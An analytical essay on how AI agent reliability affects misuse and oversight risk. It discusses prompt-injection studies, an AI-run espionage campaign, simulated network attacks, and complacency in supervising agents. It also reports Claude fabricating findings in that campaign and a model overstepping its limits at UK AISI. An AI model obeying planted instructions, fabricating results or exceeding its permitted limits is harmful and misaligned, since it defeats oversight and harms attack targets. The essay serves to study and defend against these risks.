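The argument is most convincing for models whose weights anyone can download and alter. Companies that keep the weights private prevent direct tampering, but attackers can still use prompts or edited answers. Defenders can also use the internal difference $c$ to detect when a model is moving toward a harmful answer. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether alignment helps attackers more than defenders. The closest existing ones study whether models obey a stranger's instructions.

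### Instructions from strangers

An agent may read web pages, emails and documents that strangers wrote. An attacker can plant an instruction in one of them, hoping the agent will treat it as a request from its user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

Some evidence suggests that models that follow instructions more reliably are also more likely to follow instructions planted by attackers. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that models that performed their tasks better also obeyed more attacks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then an old model, obeyed every attack. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) compared three Llama models that had no special defenses, and the one best at following instructions was the most vulnerable on every test. Further training against such attacks made all three more resistant.

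The later result suggests that the simple argument conflates two meanings of "following instructions", which can mean obeying any command in the text or obeying only the people entitled to give one. An agent becomes more exposed to attack as it gets more reliable at obeying any command, but getting more reliable at obeying only its user reduces that exposure.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The attacks succeeded between 0.5% and 8.5% of the time, depending on the model. A model's family and training affected its resistance more than its general capability did.

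That competition also shows that attackers benefit when models share weaknesses. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that worked on weak models rarely worked on stronger ones.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that planted instructions succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 in 0.1% of single attempts on an outside benchmark. When an attacker had 100 attempts, the success rate was 4.8%, compared with 9.6% for the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. This is good evidence that a more capable model is not necessarily more vulnerable.

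The results were less reassuring when the model operated a web browser. Without additional safeguards, 29.7% of attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded, compared with 5.9% for its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Anthropic then developed safeguards that stopped every attack in the test's 129 scenarios. The company already had these attacks, however, and new ones might get past the safeguards. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, found that attacks still succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average across the models it tested.

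### Safeguards need consistency

If predictable behavior helps attackers, one might conclude that safeguards should be unpredictable too. Simple arithmetic shows why this is usually wrong. If a safeguard lapses at random on 1% of attempts, the chance that it lapses at least once in 100 attempts is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

Attackers can often retry easily. The Princeton submission gives the example of an airline agent that approves a refund in three out of five identical attempts. A customer who isn't entitled to the refund could get it about 94% of the time by asking up to three times, assuming the attempts are independent.

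A perfectly consistent safeguard can still have gaps. Suppose one safeguard lapses at random on 1% of attempts, while another always stops 99% of attack types and never stops the remaining 1%:

| Situation | Lapses at random | Always misses the same attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one attack type succeeds at least once in 100 tries | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that at least one of 100 different attack types succeeds | 63% | 63% |
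| Average successes when an attack that worked once is used on 1,000 copies | 10 | 1,000 |

Consistency protects very well against an attacker who repeats the same attack, but it gives no extra protection against one who tries many different attacks. It also makes each gap far more useful to an attacker who finds it. As with other repeated errors, though, one fix can close the gap in every copy of the system.

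Real safeguards combine both patterns. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated ordinary programs on a screen without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded. The lower measured rate suggests that the model resisted consistently in some situations and only occasionally in others.

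Developers can also limit the number of attempts. If the safeguard that lapses at random locks an attacker out after five tries, the chance of a breach falls from 63% to about 5%. This works only if the attacker can't open another account.

Randomized patrols also depend on consistency, because a guard whose location is hard to predict still has to stop attacks there reliably. The guard in the earlier example moved at random but always stopped attacks at their location. If the guard stopped only 90% of those attacks, the best schedule would put them at the better target about 70% of the time, and the average loss would rise from 3.3 to about 3.7.

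## Reliable capabilities in the hands of people who intend harm

Someone who has an account, or their own copy of the model, can ask an agent directly to help them cause harm, whereas people who plant instructions on web pages have to trick it. If the agent agrees, greater reliability helps this person as much as any other user, because it makes the agent more likely to finish a long job. Agents that often fail partway through a job have therefore given potential victims some protection, although nobody intended this.

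### Success over many steps

Suppose an attack has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The whole attack then succeeds with probability $p^{20}$, which is about 12% if $p$ is 90% and about 82% if $p$ is 99%. Improving each step by nine percentage points makes the attack almost seven times as likely to work.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford applied similar reasoning to real agents. He used data from METR, which records how often agents complete tasks of different lengths, measuring length by the time a human expert needs. Ord found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human work explained the data about as well as METR's more complicated curve. Each agent then has a half-life $T_{50}$, the length of task it completes half the time, and it completes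 a task of length $t$ with probability

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete a two-hour task 25% of the time. Its success rate would be 80% on tasks about a third as long as its half-life and 99% on tasks about a seventieth as long. Half-lives were doubling every seven months, so Ord estimated that agents would reach 99% success on tasks of any given length about four years after they reached 50%. If so, criminals who need near certainty would have to wait years longer for a suitable agent than those who can accept a 50% chance of success.

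The best agent in those data succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's figures for newer models:

| Model | Task length at 50% success | Task length at 80% success | Second as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10% |
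| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 18% |

The individual figures are very uncertain. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. By November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Still, the length of task the best agent completed 80% of the time grew about twelvefold between Ord's data and Mythos Preview.

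If the failure rate were constant, every share in the last column would be 32%, but all five are lower. Ord changed his mind in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. The new curve suggests that an agent is most likely to fail early in a task. It also implies that very high reliability is harder to reach than Ord first estimated, though nobody knows by how much. Two curves that fit the data about equally well differ by a factor of 20 in their estimates of the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time.

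### Hard tasks and bad luck

These curves are easy to misread because they combine many different tasks. If some tasks are easy and others are nearly impossible, the easy ones keep the average success rate up even at long lengths. The failure rate then appears to fall as a task goes on, although it may not fall within any single task. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no curve of the usual kinds can rule out a failure rate that *rises* within each task.

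METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again would help only with that last group.

Uneven difficulty across targets helps an attacker who can move on to an easier target, but it protects some targets from an attacker who wants one in particular. Suppose an agent succeeds at 99% of steps against half of all targets and at 81% of steps against the other half, for an average of 90%. A 20-step attack on a random target then works 42% of the time, compared with 12% if the agent succeeded at 90% of steps against every target. But ten attempts on the same target raise the chance of success only to 57%, whereas ten independent attempts at 12% would raise it to 73%.

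Steps can also get harder because the task is long. Zhao tested two openly available reasoning models on a series of steps, then on a series twice as long that began with the same steps. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on the shared steps when the task was longer. Much of the drop came from the longer lists in the prompt. The task was artificial, but the results suggest that testing each step of an attack separately could overstate how well a model would perform the whole attack.

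### When attackers can afford to fail

The 20-step calculation also assumes that one mistake ends the attack. If the agent notices every failed step and can retry it once, a 90% chance of success per step becomes 99%, and the chance of completing all 20 steps rises from 12% to 82%. If it notices only half of its failures, the chance of completing all 20 is 32%. Good feedback can help an attacker as much as a much more accurate model would. Network intruders often get it, because a login either works or doesn't. Somebody attempting laboratory biology may not learn for days that a step has failed, or which one it was.

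Attackers can also repeat the whole attack, unless failure gets them caught. Suppose an attacker keeps trying until the attack succeeds or a failed attempt leads to capture. If each attempt succeeds with probability $s$ and each failure leads to capture with probability $d$, the attacker eventually succeeds with probability

$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)d}.$$

| Chance that a failure leads to capture | Agent that succeeds 12% of the time | Agent that succeeds 82% of the time |
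|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 58% | 98% |
| 50% | 22% | 90% |
| 100% | 12% | 82% |

When an attacker can retry with little risk, even an unreliable agent nearly always succeeds eventually, and a more reliable one mostly saves time. Reliability matters most to attackers who get few attempts, who cannot tell what went wrong, or who are likely to be caught after a failure. Good monitoring makes failed attempts more likely to be caught, so an attacker's unreliability protects everyone else more.

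### An espionage campaign with fabricated results

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack in which the AI's unreliability hindered the attackers. In September 2025, the company discovered that a group it identified as Chinese state-sponsored was using Claude against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself, while people chose the targets and approved the main decisions.

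Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It reported login details that did not work and described publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

It is hard to tell how much this protected the targets. Anthropic does not say why most of the intrusions failed, and well-defended networks could explain it as well as fabricated results could. Checking the results may not have taken long. In one sequence Anthropic outlines, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage. That is a small burden for experienced intruders. Anthropic warns that groups with less experience and fewer resources can now potentially carry out large attacks, but fabrication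 probably holds these groups back more, because novices might not be able to tell a real finding from an invented one.

The campaign also shows how failure can lead to detection. Anthropic noticed the attack because it went on for so long, then banned accounts as it identified them over the following ten days. A more reliable agent might have needed fewer requests, making the attack harder to notice.

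### Simulated attacks on networks

Five months after that report, Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that made fewer mistakes. It solved each of the 35 challenges in one standard cybersecurity test in all ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably in a later test, although that test left out some of the browser's normal defenses.

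Attacking a whole network is a better test of whether a model can complete many linked steps. Outside testers gave Mythos Preview simulated networks with common weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords. According to Anthropic, it was the first model to complete one of these private simulations from start to finish. It also completed a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more, which no other leading model had done. The testers concluded that it could, on its own, attack at least small business networks with weak security.

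The model did not complete another simulation, of a network that controls industrial equipment. In a separate test, it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software. These failures are not firm limits, because the model's performance was still rising when it reached the testers' cap on how much text it could process.

The simulations also lacked many of the defenses that real networks often have. Without monitoring, a failed attempt has almost no consequences for the agent, as in the top row of the table above. Real monitoring could put an attacker closer to the bottom row, where unreliability matters much more. Completing a simulation shows that the model can find a route through the network, but not that it would do so reliably when a mistake could alert someone.

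### Novices in a biology laboratory

Biology is a harder test of whether AI can replace expertise, because a person has to carry out the steps by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use ordinary internet sources, either alone or with leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous biological requests.

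For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks.

| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
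| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but the models did seem to help people get further. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

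The models' errors help explain the small effect. On the task that involved DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but those requests were no more likely to be correct. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The trial could not have detected a moderate effect because only nine people completed the core tasks. It also tested models that are now more than a year old. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger benefit on tasks that novices did entirely on a computer, where AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. This suggests that AI helped novices more with answering biology questions than with laboratory work, though the two studies also differed in other ways.

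By June 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Mythos 5 as capable of helping people make known biological or chemical weapons. It judged that the model had not reached its threshold for new kinds of weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. Such groups already have people with laboratory skills, so a trial with novices is weak evidence of how much the model would help them.

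### Whether defenders gain as much

In its account of the espionage campaign, Anthropic says it keeps releasing such models because the same abilities help people find and repair weaknesses. Its own investigators used Claude extensively to analyze the attack.

Whether this offsets the harm depends partly on who searches first. Suppose a software company and an attacker each search once with the same model, and each search finds any given flaw with probability $r$. The company searches first and fixes what it finds. If the two searches are independent, the probability that the company misses a given flaw and the attacker then finds it is $r(1-r)$. Fixes protect only the users who install them, so the last column shows the case where half of users do.

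| Chance that a search finds the flaw | Only the attacker has the model | Company searches first, all users install the fix | Company searches first, half of users install it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 38% |
| 90% | 90% | 9% | 50% |
| 99% | 99% | 1% | 50% |

The figures give the chance that a particular user is exposed to the flaw. If everyone installs the fix, the danger first rises and then falls as the model becomes more reliable, because a very thorough search leaves the attacker little to find. If half of users don't install it, the danger keeps rising, though more slowly than if only the attacker had the model.

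Attackers and defenders may do better or worse than this, because the same model tends to find the same flaws. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes in the first Firefox test used the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed. So a company that searches first with the same model is likely to find the flaws an attacker would find. But when the testers removed those two flaws, the model succeeded with others.

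This argument is strongest for software that its makers can update quickly. Many hospitals and factories run old equipment that is hard to update, while their attackers get the better model immediately. In biology, defenders can develop tests, vaccines and treatments, but they cannot quickly make everyone immune.

### When refusals offset the added capability

A developer can also make a model more reliable at refusing harmful requests. Mythos Preview was harder to misuse than the less capable Opus 4.6, so refusals can improve along with capability. The two improvements need not be equal, though. Let $a$ be the chance that an attacker gets past the refusals and $s$ the chance that the model then completes the attack. The attack works with probability

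$$a \times s.$$

If a new model halves $a$ but raises $s$ from 12% to 82%, attacks become more than three times as likely to work. The developer would have to cut $a$ by about 85% to keep the risk from rising. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured both quantities for the same real attacks. But a fall in misuse success alone doesn't show that a more capable model is safer, especially if the model can also do more damage when an attack succeeds.

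Long attacks do give safeguards more chances to work. If each of 20 requests has an independent 10% chance of triggering a refusal, and one refusal ends the attack, only 12% of attacks get through. But the chances may not be independent. The operators of the espionage campaign hid their purpose from Claude, and each task looked legitimate on its own, so a model that missed the purpose once was likely to miss it again. An attacker may also rephrase a refused request instead of giving up. Safeguards that look at a whole series of requests, and bans for people who keep trying, are therefore more useful than better judgment about each request.

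All of this requires the developer to control access to the model. When anyone can download a model's weights, the developer cannot monitor requests, ban an account or withdraw the model. One skilled user can also train the refusals away and share the result with everyone else. For such a model, $a$ is close to 100% for anyone willing to look for an altered copy. Defenders can download the model too, which may be enough to protect against attacks on software flaws that they can fix quickly. Otherwise, the only remaining barriers are the difficulty of the task itself, including obtaining materials, and the model's lack of knowledge or skill. A developer who plans to release the weights should therefore judge the model by what it can do without refusals.

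### One model with different safeguards

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organizations that maintain important software because of the model's cybersecurity abilities. The organizations were given access for defensive security work through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's safety policy did not require this restriction. Anthropic monitored these partners for misuse but did not automatically block their requests, because real defensive work can look like an attack.

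In June 2026, Anthropic began offering a new model in two forms. It released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners and made Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights and additional safeguards, available to everyone. Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of this kind.

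When Fable's safeguards detect a sensitive topic in Anthropic's apps, an older, weaker model (initially Claude Opus 4.8) answers instead. Mistaken blocks do less harm this way because the user still gets an answer. The switch also means Fable performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. Anthropic says breaking the cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". But the substitute is always the most recent Opus model, so the help available to a blocked attacker improves with each Opus release.

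Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August the company cut its biology blocks by about 85% to reduce such mistakes, but still barred work that could serve harmful ends, such as virology and toxicology. Legitimate researchers in those fields then needed another way to get access.

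Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes trusted access programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. By November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) was inviting organizations in both fields to apply for the less restricted version through expanded verification programs. Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with strong safeguards, remained available to everyone.

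This arrangement lets defenders use abilities that the public version blocks, but widening access increases the risk of misuse. If each approved organization has a 0.1% chance per year of an employee or thief misusing its access, the chance of at least one such case is about 5% a year with 50 organizations and over 99% with 5,000. Monitoring can limit the damage. Keeping the program very small lowers this risk but leaves out many of the hospitals, local governments and small companies that attackers might target.

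Restricted access also controls only who can instruct the model. It would not by itself have prevented the incident at UK AISI, where the testers were authorized to use Mythos 5 and the model overstepped its limits. And it protects the public only until someone else releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic tries to delay this by blocking attempts to train other models on Fable's answers, but it cannot stop competitors from developing the same abilities independently.

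## How reliable systems come to be trusted with more and checked less

A good record can make a system more dangerous even when nobody means any harm. People who see an agent succeed again and again give it more tasks and wider access, and they check its work less. Each of these decisions may be sensible, but together they can add more risk than the lower failure rate removes.

### The expected-harm calculation

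Suppose a failure does harm only if nobody notices it in time. Then

$$\text{expected harm} = N \times f \times u \times s,$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks, $f$ is the failure rate, $u$ is the chance that a failure goes unnoticed, and $s$ is the average severity of an unnoticed failure. The table applies this to an invented company that replaces its agent with a better one.

| | Old agent | New agent, same jobs | New agent, riskier jobs |
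|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failure rate | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Failures that go unnoticed | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Severity | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Expected harm | 2 | 0.9 | 9 |

The new agent fails a tenth as often, but once the company trusts it with riskier jobs, it does four and a half times as much harm. Using 1 for the old agent and 2 for the new one, the upgrade reduces total harm only if

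$$\frac{N_2}{N_1} \times \frac{u_2}{u_1} \times \frac{s_2}{s_1} < \frac{f_1}{f_2}.$$

In the last column, the left side is 1 × 4.5 × 10 = 45 and the right side is 10. To break even on the riskier jobs, the new agent's failure rate would have to be about 0.022%.

The middle column shows that less checking doesn't always cancel the gain from greater reliability. The old checks missed 20% of failures, so abandoning them could multiply harm by at most five, while the failure rate fell tenfold. If the old checks had missed only 1% of failures, abandoning them would have multiplied harm by 100. Increases in the number of tasks or their severity can multiply harm without any such limit.

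Checking less can also be the right decision. Suppose a check costs $2 and catches 80% of failures, each of which does $1,000 of damage. At a failure rate of 1%, the check prevents $8 of damage per task on average and is worth doing. At 0.1%, it prevents only 80 cents. A user who bears the damage then saves a net $1.20 per task by dropping the check, although the expected damage rises from 20 cents to $1. If a customer or a patient bears the damage instead, the user saves the full $2 and has little reason to keep checking.

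The formula also leaves out benefits. A company that gives an agent ten times as much useful work may reasonably accept somewhat more total harm, at least if the people harmed share in the benefits.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Engineers and psychologists noticed the problem in factories and cockpits decades ago. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers who automate a plant usually leave the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong, and that automation makes people worse at both jobs.

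Reliable systems are hard to monitor because so little happens. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a source of information that barely changes for more than about half an hour. Operators will not monitor equipment effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic control system may also compensate for a developing fault, hiding the fault until it is out of control.

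Taking over from an automated system is hard because skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly in a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After months of only watching, an expert may perform like an inexperienced operator. People usually have to take over because something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than normal at a time when their skills have faded. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of the time depended on former manual operators, whose successors would never learn the same skills. She suggested that the most successful systems, which rarely need human help, may need the most spending on training.

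She based her argument on other people's research and on industrial experience. Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested it experimentally in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice any it missed. The share of malfunctions the system caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

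After about 20 minutes, people using a system with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people using one whose reliability changed. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the system's reliability. So people in this experiment became complacent when the automation was steady and they had other work to do. Many users of AI agents are in that situation, because they start the agent on a task so that they can do something else. But the experiment mainly compared steady with changing reliability, so it doesn't show that a system with fewer failures makes people more complacent.

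A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared smaller and larger degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of the work at one stage, or if it went beyond gathering and analyzing information to choosing actions and carrying them out. More automation went with better performance while everything worked, with an average rank correlation of 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1, but with worse performance when the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). Performance after a breakdown suffered much more when the automation went from analyzing information to choosing the action, but this result came from only six experiments that the researchers singled out afterward.

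These figures concern how much the automation did, not its reliability. Most participants were students working on simplified tasks, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments of this kind can predict what people will do in complex workplaces. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on partly automated cars as mixed, with some studies recording many more glances away from the road and others not. There is good evidence that people can become poor monitors of automation, but much weaker evidence on how large the effect will be in any particular job.

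### How people supervise coding agents

Records of AI agent use now show some of the same changes outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked permission before each action unless the user turned on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

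Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many failures users catch. In 17% of interruptions, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% the user already had enough help. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting, or more skilled, from the start.

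The same data show people delegating longer jobs. The longest 0.1% of uninterrupted turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' trust and ambitions were growing as well as the agent's abilities. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Across other companies' agents, people were involved to some degree in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where each step is harder to follow. Most actions were low in severity, however, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

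Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

None of this measures $u$, the chance that a failure goes unnoticed, but an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) comes closer. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through, one of the agent's permission requests showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

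For these testers, $u$ was about 86% overall and 95% late in a session. People who risk losing their own code may look more carefully than paid testers in an artificial environment. Ordinary users approve 97% of permission requests, but this proves little because most requests are harmless. They reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they seem to think about larger, less frequent decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the loss of attention to routine requests "approval fatigue".

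An automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and it did equally well late in a session. The testers refused only six of the commands it missed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%. In August 2026, Anthropic made this check the default for most individual and team subscribers, instead of asking about each action.

Under the break-even condition, cutting the missed share from 86% to 11% lets the number of tasks multiplied by their severity grow almost eightfold before harm rises. Teams and enterprise customers who use the check complete about 25% more code changes, which is far below that limit. Whether they also let the agent do more dangerous things matters more, but the experiment could not measure that. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and planted commands that are obviously dangerous may be easier for software to catch than subtle mistakes. The company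 still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### Endoscopists who lose their AI assistant

Loss of skill is harder to study than loss of attention, because researchers have to observe people working without the system they are used to. They could do this in a colonoscopy trial in Poland, where four clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. The software then switched itself on or off depending on the date. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

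The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterward, when working without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). According to Rogelberg (2025), Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that overreliance on AI was part of the cause.

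Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but included more men, which would raise it. Detection remained lower after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

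A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found no such decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes how they followed endoscopists through more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved even when working without AI, and weaker ones stayed about the same. The study was done at a single center, and its team included developers of the AI system. Neither study is conclusive, but the longer follow-up is some reason to doubt that skill loss is inevitable.

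Even if the Polish result is right, AI could help patients overall. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors gain 8.1 points in examinations with AI and lose 6.0 in those without it, a clinic's overall detection rate rises when it uses AI in more than about 43% of examinations. This assumes both figures start from the same baseline. The trials compared examinations with and without AI, so if their doctors had already lost some skill, the true gain would be smaller.

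The danger is greater when the AI fails without anyone knowing. A doctor who has lost some skill may miss the same adenoma that the AI misses, which raises $u$. Neither study measured this directly.

### The mountaineering guide

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model it had released, on essentially every dimension it could measure, but likely posed the greatest alignment-related risk. To explain how both could be true, Anthropic compared a careful, experienced mountaineering guide with a careless novice. Clients hire the expert for harder climbs, and the expert can take them to more dangerous places. If the expert halves the risk on any given climb but leads climbs ten times as dangerous, the expert's clients face five times the risk that the novice's clients do.

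Anthropic lists three ways in which greater capability raises the risk, and each fits the formula:

- When a capable model acts on a bad intention or a dangerous misunderstanding, it can do more damage. This raises $s$.
- A capable model often uses methods that an average user finds unintuitive, so casual supervision is harder. This raises $u$.
- People can usually get good results from a capable model while giving it more autonomy and more powerful tools, so they have an incentive to watch it less. This raises both $u$ and $s$, and probably $N$ as well.

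Only the last of these depends on trust. A more capable model could do more damage and be harder to follow even if its users trusted it no more than before.

Part of the argument rests on what Anthropic observed. Its staff came to use the model broadly, often with more access and less frequent human contact than earlier models had. Anthropic also saw the internal incidents described earlier, even though the model was less prone to unwanted actions than Claude Opus 4.6.

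The claim about overall risk is a judgment about what could happen rather than a measure of harm done. Anthropic concluded that greater capabilities and new uses added more risk than the model's improved alignment removed. Its separate risk assessment describes the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Neither that assessment nor the analogy gives numbers for the terms in the formula. The direction of the argument is convincing, but nobody outside the company can check whether the increases in access and severity exceeded the gain in alignment.

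In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Verma and Tkeshelashvili object that the analogy makes the risk look like a voluntary arrangement between a client and an expert, when most people affected by AI never chose the climb. They prefer to compare people to passengers on an aircraft whose engine is the AI. This is a fair criticism of what the analogy implies about consent, but the arithmetic is the same whether or not people chose the risk.

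In its risk assessment, Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview could not seriously undermine the company's safety research, partly because staff don't trust the model enough. The model makes honest mistakes, so people still review its work and validate important results in every critical part of the research. Those reviews would also catch many deliberate errors. Anthropic expects this protection to weaken as models become more reliable, since people will have less reason to check their work.

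### Why testing cannot rule out rare failures

A company that wants to relax its checks might first test the agent thoroughly. The difficulty is that rare failures take a very large number of tests to find. If an agent fails at rate $f$, independently each time, the chance that it completes $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves open at 95% confidence:

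$$(1-f)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate is below about | Failures this allows in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If a system completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 0.1%. The true rate could be far lower, but the test can't establish that. If one run fails, the testers need about 4,700 runs in total to support the same claim. A failure rate of 0.1% might be fine for drafting emails, but at that rate an agent with permission to delete customer databases could destroy a thousand of them in a million tasks.

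The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose testers reach 3,000 runs by running 100 different tasks 30 times each. If the agent makes the same mistake every time it sees a given task, like the repeating system described earlier, the 3,000 runs provide no more information than 100 would, and the limit is about 3% rather than 0.1%.

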